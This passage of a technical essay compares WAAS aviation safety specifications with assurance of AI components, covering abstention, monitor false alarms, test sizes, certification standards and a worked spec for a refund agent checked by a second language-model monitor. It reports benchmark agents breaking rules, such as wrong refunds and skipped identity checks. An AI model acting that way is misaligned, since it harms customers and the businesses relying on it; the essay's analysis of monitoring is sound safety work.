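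The detector cleared at 10:22 on May 11, and by 10:27 the protection level in Boston had fallen to 19 m. The eight-hour wait starts only when the disturbance falls below a recovery threshold, so the worst was probably over by about 02:22. The engineers chose such a long wait because of a storm in October 2003. More than four hours after sunset, a dense patch of charged particles remained over northern Florida, and the 25 stations that WAAS had at the time nearly missed it. If it had been slightly farther southwest, it could have gone undetected for a significant period. Because the detector covers the aftermath of extreme storms, WAAS can broadcast smaller bounds on other days.

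The position errors during the outage are harder to establish. Wanner plots the errors at Albuquerque, Bethel and Boston but doesn't state their values. The FAA's quarterly report gives maximum errors only for times when vertical guidance was available. The largest vertical error at those times was 8.8 m, at Bethel, against a protection level of about 39 m, and the FAA counted no hazardously misleading events.

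GPS World's *Analysis of geomagnetic storm shows need for mitigation during ionospheric disruptions* reports position errors of up to 70 m in the central United States and 10 to 20 m in the Southwest. The positions were calculated by precise point positioning, a different method from the one WAAS uses, so these are not WAAS errors. They confirm that the storm severely disturbed GPS, but not that WAAS needed to withhold vertical guidance for all 15 hours.

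A pilot who diverted to another airport would have met the same outage there. The FAA newsletter article *Sunspots or age spots?* gives this as one reason that pilots are not allowed to plan on WAAS vertical guidance at their alternate airport. They may plan on a less demanding approach of the kind that remained available during the storm. An operator with a backup for an AI component should likewise check that the backup and the component don't depend on the same model or data center.

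### Continuity

The fifteen hours without vertical guidance during the storm were about 0.7% of the 91-day quarter, so most stations in the continental United States still had guidance about 99.3% of the time, above the required 99%. The storm also had little effect on continuity, because an outage interrupts only the approaches in progress when it begins.

ICAO's standards limit the probability of such an interruption to 8 in 1 million during any 15 seconds of an approach with vertical guidance. Over 150 seconds, that adds up to about 1 in 12,500. The FAA's 1999 limit was stricter, at about 1 in 18,000. For cruising flight, ICAO's limit ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour, because the consequences of an interruption depend on the traffic and on which other navigation aids are available.

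A quarter of 91 days contains 52,416 periods of 150 seconds, so the FAA's limit allows 2.9 outages per station. Boston met the limit with two outages of vertical guidance, while Cleveland exceeded it with three. A single outage can therefore decide the result, and a quarter is too short to judge continuity. Mexico City, however, clearly exceeded the limit, with 235 outages.

The number of outages also depends on when an outage ends. The FAA counts service as restored only after the protection levels have stayed within their limits for 15 minutes. Without this rule, a protection level that kept crossing its limit could produce dozens of outages in an hour.

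An alarm in the middle of an operation can itself be dangerous. A pilot who loses guidance close to the ground must quickly climb away, reconfigure the navigation equipment and choose another approach. A monitor's own alarms add to these interruptions. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (Joerger, Racelis and colleagues, 2021) derives alert thresholds for receivers that check satellites against each other. These thresholds limit how often the receiver's own alerts interrupt an operation.

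Continuity matters for AI components that carry out long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task, and its monitor wrongly stops it at 1 step in 1,000. If these false alarms are independent, 18% of tasks will stop partway. To interrupt only 1 task in 18,000, the monitor would have to wrongly stop the agent at no more than 1 step in 3.6 million. It is more practical to check the necessary records and permissions before the agent starts. Some interruptions then become refusals to start, which reduce availability but don't leave a task half finished.

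### Components that may abstain

In machine learning, the closest equivalent of an unavailable approach is an abstention. Under *selective prediction*, a selector *g* decides for each input *x* whether the model *f* answers, in which case *g*(*x*) = 1, or abstains, in which case *g*(*x*) = 0. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines two measures:

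Coverage = P(*g*(*x*) = 1)

Selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), given *g*(*x*) = 1]

*y* is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and with this simple loss, selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The selector usually compares an uncertainty score with a threshold. Each threshold gives one coverage value and one risk value, and plotting these pairs produces the *risk-coverage curve*.

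*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Chow with working out in 1970 the best rule for abstaining. It also cites a 2017 result by Geifman and El-Yaniv, whose image classifier answered for 60% of the pictures in a standard collection. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for only 2% of the pictures it answered for.

Recent models are far more accurate, but low error rates can still cost most of the coverage. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, had Google's Gemini-3-Pro answer questions about images and return the parts of each image that supported its answer. A much smaller model then scored whether the answer was correct, whether Gemini had looked in the right place, and whether the answer fit what was there. The combined score determined which answers to keep:

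| Question set | Accuracy with no abstentions | Permitted error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, high-resolution photographs | 94.3% | 5% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k, high-resolution photographs | 90.1% | 1% | 14.4% |
| AdVQA, questions written to trip up models | 81.4% | 10% | 33.3% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, diagrams, tables and aerial images | 63.2% | 5% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz, questions from blind people | 43.6% | 20% | 8.1% |

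On HR-Bench-8k, the system had to leave more than 85% of the questions unanswered to reduce its error rate from 9.9% to 1%. A selector that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have kept 91%, since 90.1% of the answers were right and 1% of those kept could be wrong. Most of the coverage was therefore lost because the system's selector ranked some wrong answers above right ones. It still did better than a selector trained only to predict correctness, which covered 4.5%.

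Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, as in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026). A smaller area is better, but the selector with the smaller area can be the wrong one for a particular requirement. On HR-Bench-8k, the correctness-only selector had the smaller area, 3.5 against 4.4, but covered less than a third as many questions as the other selector at a 1% error rate. A specification should therefore state the coverage required at the permitted risk.

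The choice of confidence score matters for language models too. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the average probability a model assigns to the words of an answer with the model's own check of that answer. For Qwen-7B, a small open model, the self-check raised coverage at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions. At 80% coverage on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the error rate was higher with the self-check (39.5%) than with a simpler score based on the total probability of the answer (37.5%).

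These error rates are also averages over the questions answered, so they don't meet the WAAS panel's standard of protecting each user under the worst permitted conditions. Coverage is an average too, so a component with 99% coverage might abstain on scattered inputs or fail to answer at all for several days a year. The specification should also limit the longest outage and set a minimum coverage for each important condition.

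### When most alarms are false

Suppose a component makes a dangerous error in 1 of 10,000 outputs. Its monitor catches every such error but also raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 good outputs. In a million outputs, there are 100 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about ten of every eleven alarms are false. In general,

P(error, given alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the rate of dangerous errors, *d* is the share of them that the monitor detects, and *f* is the false-alarm rate on good outputs. Improving the component makes its alarms less credible. If dangerous errors fall to 1 in 100,000 and the monitor stays the same, about 100 of every 101 alarms are false.

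These false alarms reduce availability by only 0.1% when software responds by withholding the output, but they can also weaken integrity when a person has to respond. In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a reviewer did the same when only 1 alarm in 11 was true, and could not tell which, about 91 of the 100 dangerous errors would get through even though the monitor had flagged them all.

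Experienced staff may do better. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues studied 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions, and found that 45% of the alerts were false. Centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers were ignoring true ones. The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert. A clerk who sees only a warning beside a finished letter has much less information. An operator can measure how reviewers respond to warnings by planting known errors among the outputs, and should count any that reviewers ignore as missed detections.

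### Uptime

Companies that sell access to AI models often promise a percentage of uptime. A common figure for cloud services is 99.9% a month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Such promises generally count only failed or unanswered requests as downtime, so a prompt but wrong answer counts as uptime. By the same measure, WAAS was up during the storm of May 2024 because it kept broadcasting, even though no pilot in the continental United States could use its vertical guidance.

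To report availability as WAAS does, a provider would count only the requests answered while the system meets a stated integrity requirement. Suppose a service had 99.9% uptime and the 14.4% coverage that Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured on HR-Bench-8k at a permitted error rate of 1%. Its availability would be 0.999 × 14.4%, or about 14.4%. Raising uptime to 99.99% would add about 0.01 percentage points, while a perfect selector would raise availability to about 91%.

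## Showing that the integrity requirement is met

The most direct way to show that a system meets its integrity requirement is to run it with its monitor and count the dangerous errors that raise no alert. For a limit of 1 in 10 million, this takes about 30 million trials without one such error, so engineers can rarely support such a claim by testing alone.

### The size of a test

Let *p* be the true probability of an unannounced dangerous error per trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, testers choose *n* so that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

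(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

When *p* is 1 in 10 million, *n* is 29.96 million. A test plan that allows one failure needs 47 million trials, and one that allows two needs 63 million. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 million, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30 million trials, which would fail a test that allows none.

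Flying 30 million approaches one after another, at 150 seconds each, would take 142 years. Commercial flights in the United States make that many landings in less than three years, but using them as the test would mean testing with passengers on board.

Confirming a limit of one failure a year takes about three failure-free years however heavily people use the system, because the allowed failure rate per decision falls as the number of decisions rises. The online service in the earlier example makes a billion decisions a day and would complete 30 million in 43 minutes. To fail only once a year, though, it needs a failure rate of 2.7 in a trillion, and showing that takes 1.1 trillion decisions without a failure, or three years.

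Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for flight software that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

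Debugging doesn't solve the problem. In one set of data that Butler and Finelli reanalyzed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the testers would have needed to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a program receives only one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many AI components are closer to this exception than to flight software. Developers can run thousands of copies of a document checker in parallel, so they may well be able to test it on 30 million cases.

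Judging 30 million outputs is harder. At one minute per output, reviewers would need 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years. An automatic grader is faster, but someone has to measure how many dangerous errors it misses, and missing half of them doubles the required number of trials. The cases also have to be independent and representative of actual use. Thirty million variations on 1,000 templates may provide little more evidence than 1,000 trials.

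Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record tells us about the future. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion has watched a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The observer should then give it this probability of running for a further time *t*:

P(no failure for a further *t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

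A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To be 95% sure of 10 million more uses without a failure, the observer would need to have seen 190 million failure-free uses.

An observer may have good reasons to start with more confidence, such as a simple design, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers with 1,000 hours of test data can conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they essentially believed it before the test.

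### Testing the component and the monitor separately

Since the integrity risk is the component's rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the monitor's miss rate for those errors, testers might try to establish each factor on its own. A limit of 1 in 10 million could be split into 1 dangerous error in 1,000 uses and 1 miss in 10,000 dangerous errors. By the 3/*p* rule, the first limit takes about 3,000 trials without a dangerous error. The second takes 30,000 dangerous errors, all of which the monitor has to catch. (For 95% confidence in both limits at once, the numbers rise to about 3,700 and 37,000.)

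This saves 99.9% of the testing only if the testers can get 30,000 errors without waiting for them to occur naturally. A component that makes one dangerous error in 1,000 uses needs 30 million uses to produce that many, and a component that makes one in 10,000 needs 300 million, so waiting saves nothing. The testers also need a way to find errors without the monitor, because otherwise they would never see the ones it misses.

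The split saves effort only if testers can produce errors faster than they occur in service and the produced errors resemble the real ones. Suppose a monitor catches all 30,000 planted errors but misses every error of a kind that nobody planted. If that kind makes up 1% of the component's errors in service, the monitor's real miss rate is at least 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit.

Choosing hard inputs is better than planting errors, because the component then makes its own errors. If it fails on one hard input in ten, 300,000 such inputs yield 30,000 errors. However, the monitor's measured miss rate applies only to hard inputs. If half of the errors in service occur on ordinary inputs, the testers have learned almost nothing about how often the monitor misses those errors.

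Testers can't easily confirm that two parts fail independently, either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent failures would coincide about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually coincided once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, which testers might take as evidence of independence.

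Small tests on real errors are still worth doing because they can rule a monitor out. A monitor that misses 5 of the first 100 errors can be rejected without collecting the other 29,900.

### How the FAA approved WAAS

The FAA could not wait 142 years either, so it approved WAAS based mainly on analysis. The FAA's earlier navigation aids were simple, and each served a small area, so a flaw in one affected few aircraft. Many years of operation had also shown them to be safe. WAAS is complex and centralized, and it guides aircraft across the whole country. The FAA wanted proof that it was safe before pilots relied on it.

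According to Walter and colleagues, concerns arose in late 1999 about the original design and the process for proving it safe. The FAA responded by setting up the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel, which first met in early 2000. Its members came from the FAA, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Stanford University, Zeta, MITRE and Raytheon, which was building WAAS.

Over its first two years, the panel redesigned several parts of WAAS that could not be shown to meet the requirement. It worked through the threats one at a time. Each threat had a share of the permitted risk, and the engineers had to show that the broadcast bounds covered any error the monitors might miss within that share.

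Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of a million approaches, and its share of the allowed integrity risk is 1 in 100 million per approach. The monitor may then miss the fault once in 100 times. If the monitor's measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5 m and it raises an alarm at 2.5 m, it detects an error of 3.7 m 99 times in 100. It misses smaller errors more often, so the broadcast bound has to cover errors of up to 3.7 m.

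The engineers got the numbers for such a calculation from physics, data and simulation. They used physics to work out which conditions would be worst and how to sort the measurements. They then needed data from those conditions, including many climates for the lower atmosphere, the peak of the 11-year solar cycle for the ionosphere, and the most cluttered sites for reflected signals. They used simulations to check that the resulting models agreed with the observations. The first plan for collecting data was not always enough. The engineers knew about the solar cycle from the start, but they also observed severe storms that required a special data collection.

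The panel's analysis could include a threat even if nobody had ever observed it on the GPS signal that WAAS users receive. One example was a satellite fault that makes two parts of the signal, the code and the carrier wave, drift apart. The panel included it because it had happened on WAAS's own satellites and on a newer GPS signal. The FAA commissioned WAAS in July 2003, more than three years after the panel first met.

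### Why a clean triangle chart was not proof

If a system is safe, all the points on its triangle chart should lie above the diagonal. But an unsafe system can produce the same chart, so the panel did not accept such a chart as proof of safety.

The chart contains far fewer independent measurements than points. A station that records its error once a second adds 31.5 million points a year, but these don't satisfy the 30-million rule because errors persist from one second to the next. The points represent at most about 210,000 independent periods of 150 seconds. From August 2000 through 2025, a single station would have collected about 5.3 million such periods. If none contained a failure, they would support an upper limit on the failure probability of only about 1 in 1.8 million per period, at 95% confidence. Data from other stations help less than the number of stations suggests, because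 the stations observe many of the same satellites through the same storms.

The chart also combines data from different conditions. A year of quiet ionosphere adds many points but gives little evidence of how the system will perform in the next storm. A fault can also be present in the data without showing on the chart. In the simulation described earlier, all 3,724 satellite arrangements contained a faulty satellite, yet the chart looked safe until some of the other satellites dropped out. Walter and colleagues cite later work by Sakai and colleagues that demonstrated this effect in real data with much smaller errors.

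A benchmark result that shows no failures in an AI component has the same weaknesses. In the earlier example, a radar hid a camera network's errors.

### Guarding a learned component

The WAAS proof depended on knowing how each part of the system works. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider it infeasible to understand machine learning this well, because training produces the behavior and nobody can read the reasons for it from the fitted parameters. They would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventional software that engineers can verify.

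Understanding also reduces the amount of testing needed. Without other information, *n* failure-free hours give even odds of another *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, the same test makes about 10*n* more failure-free hours likely. A fleet that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year then needs 10,000 hours of testing beforehand, and the first year's record supports the forecast for the second. They warn that learned components may not qualify for this reduction, because the usual grounds for the initial 95% confidence are missing.

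Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, deliver "very low confidence". They are also skeptical of developers who respond to a fault only by adjusting the same model, and compare this practice to a fox guarding a henhouse.

Guards have limits too. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them, which usually takes another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and propose layers of guards, each simpler than the one it protects, with conventional software as the last layer. A guard can also enforce the wrong rule. By their account, faulty requirements have caused accidents of modern aircraft, but failures to verify software against its requirements have caused none. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt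 with the failure of a single sensor.

Proofs can now provide strong evidence for simple guards. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no class of problems for which a proof gave practically complete assurance. Engineers have since produced machine-checked proofs for much larger programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Littlewood and Strigini's other objection still stands, because a proof applies to a formal description of the world and can't reveal that the description is wrong.

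### Building a case for the learned component itself

Other researchers try to justify some trust in the network. Some assign it a failure probability, as in the runway sign and freight train studies described earlier. Others argue from how developers built and checked it.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, used the existing aviation software standard, DO-178C. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers normally have to trace code to detailed requirements, which is impossible for a network's parameters. Dmitriev and colleagues treated the trained network itself as a detailed requirement. At level D, which covers minor failures, the standard's objectives for detailed requirements do not apply, so this tracing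 is not required.

The argument complies with the standard only because level D requires so little, and the same argument doesn't extend to levels A to C. Compliance also doesn't show how often the network is wrong. One of the standard's measures is the share of the code that the tests execute, but Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which a single random input executed all of a network's code. This can happen because the network's behavior is determined by its parameters, which hardly affect which lines run.

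In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried to make a case for level A. The FAA sponsored the work, but the work is not FAA policy. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway's center line after touchdown, using three cameras that each feed a neural network. The case has to establish that the requirements capture what people want, that the system meets them, and that nothing else in the system does unacceptable harm.

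The third property is the hardest to show, because engineers can't inspect a network for harmful parts. Paul and colleagues accept that a network may give a wrong answer on an ordinary-looking image it has never seen, and they rely on the software that receives its output to detect such errors. That software must announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. But if the networks share training data, they could agree on a wrong position without triggering an alarm.

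The example network learned from simulated images of one runway, and its mean squared error was four to six times as large at night as in other conditions. Paul and colleagues do not prescribe how developers should demonstrate each premise of the argument. A reviewer could ask for a failure probability as evidence, but the argument doesn't include one.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, by NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists the evidence that a certifier should see but does not specify how much is enough for a given level of danger. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that formal methods cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Developers therefore still need to apply the 3/*p* rule.

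### What the standards accept

Safety standards were cautious about failure probabilities for software long before neural networks. DO-178C does not set any, because its developers had no confidence in the available methods for predicting them. IEC 61508, the industrial standard, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini describe a compromise in the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines let a safety case assume a failure probability for critical software, but no lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand.

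Standards for machine learning are newer, and several were unfinished at the end of 2025:

| Document | Scope | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Machine learning in aviation that assists people or works with them | Published in 2024 as guidance; formal rulemaking proposal followed in November 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Development and certification of aviation products with machine learning | Draft |
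| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety functions across industries | Draft |

Neither the 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a failure probability that developers may claim for a learned component, or a number of tests that would establish one. Developers can propose a figure, but they have to justify it case by case. Anyone who relies on these documents should check for later editions, especially of the two drafts.

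### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

If 30 million trials are too many, developers of language models might extrapolate from fewer, using the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has its own probability of producing a given harmful behavior. The researchers estimate these probabilities for a sample of queries and look at the largest ones. The largest probability tends to rise in a regular way as the sample grows, and extreme-value theory lets them extend the trend to many more queries.

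This method uses more information than a count of failures. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer would probably pass a single test, but its probability still contributes to the trend. The researchers made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so 30,000 test queries could support a forecast for 30 million.

The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the trend. Suppose the largest probability among 30,000 queries is 1 in 100,000. At 30 million queries, it will reach about 1 in 800 if it grows as the 0.7th power of the number of queries, but 1 in 200, four times as high, if the power is 0.9. The researchers suggest that future work could test how well the curve fits, model whether the sample captures the tail, and add uncertainty estimates. A specification would need all three, because a best estimate can't serve as an upper limit.

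The method also assumes that future queries resemble the sample. The researchers studied changes in the number of queries, but not in their kind. They propose building test sets from earlier use or small trials with real users. This works poorly if a new group of users arrives or someone starts attacking the system. Developers can also search for prompts that trigger a behavior. This may reveal failures that no sample contains, but it doesn't show how often they will occur in service. For now, such forecasts are better for finding a problem before release than for proving that a limit holds.

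### What evidence survives an update

All this evidence applies to one version of the system. The FAA has updated the WAAS table of ionospheric threats only six times since 2003, and engineers can recalculate it from stored measurements when the method changes. Developers, however, often replace AI models within months. Agogino and colleagues treat a retrained network as a new model, even if its task and structure stay the same.

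Suppose a component handles 10,000 uses a day and its developers replace it after 90 days. Even with no failures in 900,000 uses, they can claim only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 300,000, at 95% confidence, and by then the component is out of service. Developers can't always keep the old model. The National Academies point out that a system on public roads will keep meeting new kinds of objects, so its developers have to keep retraining it.

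A small change doesn't justify much more confidence than a large one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, and that the only way to trust a repair seems to be a long run without failures. They also cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

Some evidence does carry over:

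| Evidence | After the developers replace the model |
|---|---|
| Hazards, alert limits and permitted probabilities | Still valid if the task, users and surroundings are the same |
| Proof of a fixed rule, such as a refund limit | Still valid if the rule's inputs and the model's permissions are the same |
| Test cases with known answers | Reusable, unless the new model learned from them, but the developers must run them again |
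| The component's error rate | Needs a new measurement |
| The monitor's miss rate | Needs a new measurement even if the monitor is unchanged, because the new model makes different errors |
| Calibration of the error bounds | Needs new calculations from the new model's errors |
| Record of earlier versions | Weak evidence about the developers' process |

Littlewood and Strigini's analysis shows that a process's past success is weak evidence that its next product will meet its requirement. If *n* earlier products all met theirs, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of doing so too. After ten successful versions, the observer should still give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Fixed rules are therefore especially valuable in systems that change often, since engineers can verify the rules once and keep the result.

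### Who checks the evidence

The WAAS panel's job was to assess safety independently, but it was not entirely separate from the program. The FAA ran WAAS and created the panel, and Raytheon had engineers on it. The panel's strength came from its influence on the design and from the FAA's decision not to put WAAS into service until the proof was complete.

AI companies have recently given outside assessors more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

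These assessors are more separate from the developer's organization than the WAAS panel was. The terms described here cover access and publication, but the panel could also get parts of the system redesigned. A specification can give an assessor similar influence by requiring the assessor's approval before each new version goes into service.

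## A worked specification for a language-model agent

Amazon's cloud division already sells customer-service software with agents that handle refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). This specification is for a fictional online shop that receives a million refund requests a year, and all its numbers are illustrative. The agent is a language model that reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and approves the refund, refuses it or passes the request to a clerk. A second language model, the monitor, checks each approved payment before the shop sends the money.

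| Line | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Decide refund requests and order payment of the approved ones |
| Accuracy | Correct decision, with the amount right to within $1, on at least 97% of requests |
| Hazardous error | A payment that exceeds what the shop owes the recipient, under its policy and records, by more than the alert limit |
| Alert limit | $500 |
| Unit of exposure | One action, meaning the agent's handling of one request |
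| Integrity risk | One hazardous payment without a timely alert in 10 million actions |
| Conditions covered | Written requests in English about orders from the past 90 days; deliberate manipulation has a separate requirement |
| Time to alert | Before the payment system releases the money; no answer from the monitor within 30 seconds counts as an alarm |
| Fallback | The payment stays on hold, and a clerk decides within one working day |
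| Availability | The agent accepts at least 95% of covered requests while meeting the other requirements, with no outage longer than four hours |
| Continuity | At most 1 in 100 accepted requests goes to a clerk before the agent finishes |
| Evidence | Tests of the current agent and monitor that support the integrity risk at 95% confidence |

Measuring the error in dollars puts several mistakes on one scale. A payment to the wrong person, whom the shop owes nothing, counts in full, as does a second payment for the same order. A wrongly refused refund counts against accuracy but is not hazardous, since the customer can appeal to a clerk. If the agent could also reveal one customer's address to another, that harm would need its own limit and probability.

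The definition refers to the shop's policy and records so that two reviewers can reach the same verdict. A customer who lies convincingly about a broken vase may get an undeserved refund, but a clerk with the same records would have issued it too.

The availability and continuity lines determine how many clerks the fallback needs. If the agent turns away 5% of requests at the start and hands over 1% of the rest, clerks receive 59,500 requests a year. At five minutes each, that is almost 5,000 hours of work, or about three full-time clerks.

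### The target and what tests can support

The shop's owners would accept one undetected hazardous payment in ten years. The agent takes 10 million actions in that time, so the limit on integrity risk is 1 in 10 million per action. This equals the FAA's figure for WAAS only because the example uses round numbers. The limit is an average, so an agent that exactly met it would still have a 26% chance of making two or more such payments in ten years.

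Suppose testers run the agent on 3,000 past requests and find no hazardous errors. They then show the monitor 300 hazardous errors, and it catches them all. With 95% confidence for each test, the results support these limits:

| Quantity | Test result | Upper limit | At a million actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's rate of hazardous errors | 0 in 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 errors |
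| Monitor's miss rate | 0 in 300 | About 1 in 100 | – |
| Integrity risk, the product of the two | – | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 hazardous payments |
| Target | – | 1 in 10 million | 1 in ten years |

The evidence falls short of the target by a factor of 100. The agent may be much better than the limit suggests, but these tests can't show it. The testers can be only about 90% confident that both limits hold at once. To be 95% confident, they would need about 3,700 requests and 370 errors.

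The first test produced no hazardous errors, so the testers have to get the 300 errors for the second test by giving the agent unusually hard requests, using earlier versions of it, or inventing the errors themselves. Errors from any of these sources may differ from those the agent makes in service.

Suppose the agent and the monitor misread the returns policy in the same way, this misreading causes 20% of the agent's hazardous errors, and the 300 test errors include none of that kind. The monitor then misses at least 1 error in 5. If the agent makes one hazardous error in 1,000 actions, the shop makes at least 200 hazardous payments a year, even though both tests had perfect results. The first test can mislead in the same way if, for example, all 3,000 requests date from spring and so include none of the returns that follow Christmas.

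### How current agents perform

Published measurements suggest that 3,000 requests without a hazardous error may be a lot to expect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which simulated customers want refunds, cancellations or changes to bookings. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because of flaws such as wrong answer keys.

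The study treats accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, as separate from reliability. It divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in all. Each dimension only partly matches something in a WAAS specification:

| Dimension | What the study measures | Closest part of a WAAS specification |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, similar steps and similar costs | None |
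| Robustness | Accuracy with reworded requests, failing tools or changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy | Conditions covered, but WAAS has to meet its full requirement in each condition |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence in its work, from 0 to 100, matches its results | Protection level, but that bounds the size of an error |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severely | Integrity, but that concerns only errors without a timely warning |

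Each task's score for consistency of results is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that fails every time scores 1. The preprint used a different formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, so its range of 30% to 75% is out of date. High consistency makes failures easier to find and fix, but it does not make them safe. A refund agent that overpays for the same product every time would be perfectly consistent, much like the WAAS antennas with fixed biases.

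Rabanser and colleagues leave out availability because they think it depends on the infrastructure that runs the model. Uptime does, but availability in the WAAS sense also falls when the agent refers a request to a clerk. The study also has no counterpart to the time to alert.

Its main finding is that accuracy has improved faster than reliability. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines both benchmarks, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks and had an overall reliability score of 0.69. The most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85. It was about four times closer than the least accurate agent to a perfect score for accuracy, but only about twice as close for reliability. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

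Two pages of results, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show the same separation on the airline tasks:

| Measure | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of results | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Chance that a success gets a higher confidence rating than a failure | 57% | 72% |
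| Runs without a rule violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of runs without a violation fell slightly. The drop means little, because it may come from a single run. The study describes five runs per task, but these percentages fit three runs per task, or 78 in total, with violations in 4 and 5 of them. The severity scores imply that each model committed at least one violation of the highest grade, because the average weight of its violations was above the 0.5 assigned to a medium one.

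The study found a violation in about 1 run in 16, far above 1 in 1,000, but the two figures measure different things. The study counted skipped identity checks as well as wrong payments, and a language model judged the violations. However, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. Even if the study had found no violations, its 26 different tasks would support a limit of only about 1 in 9.

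The confidence ratings would also be a poor way to choose which payments a clerk should check. On the airline tasks, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating right results from wrong ones.

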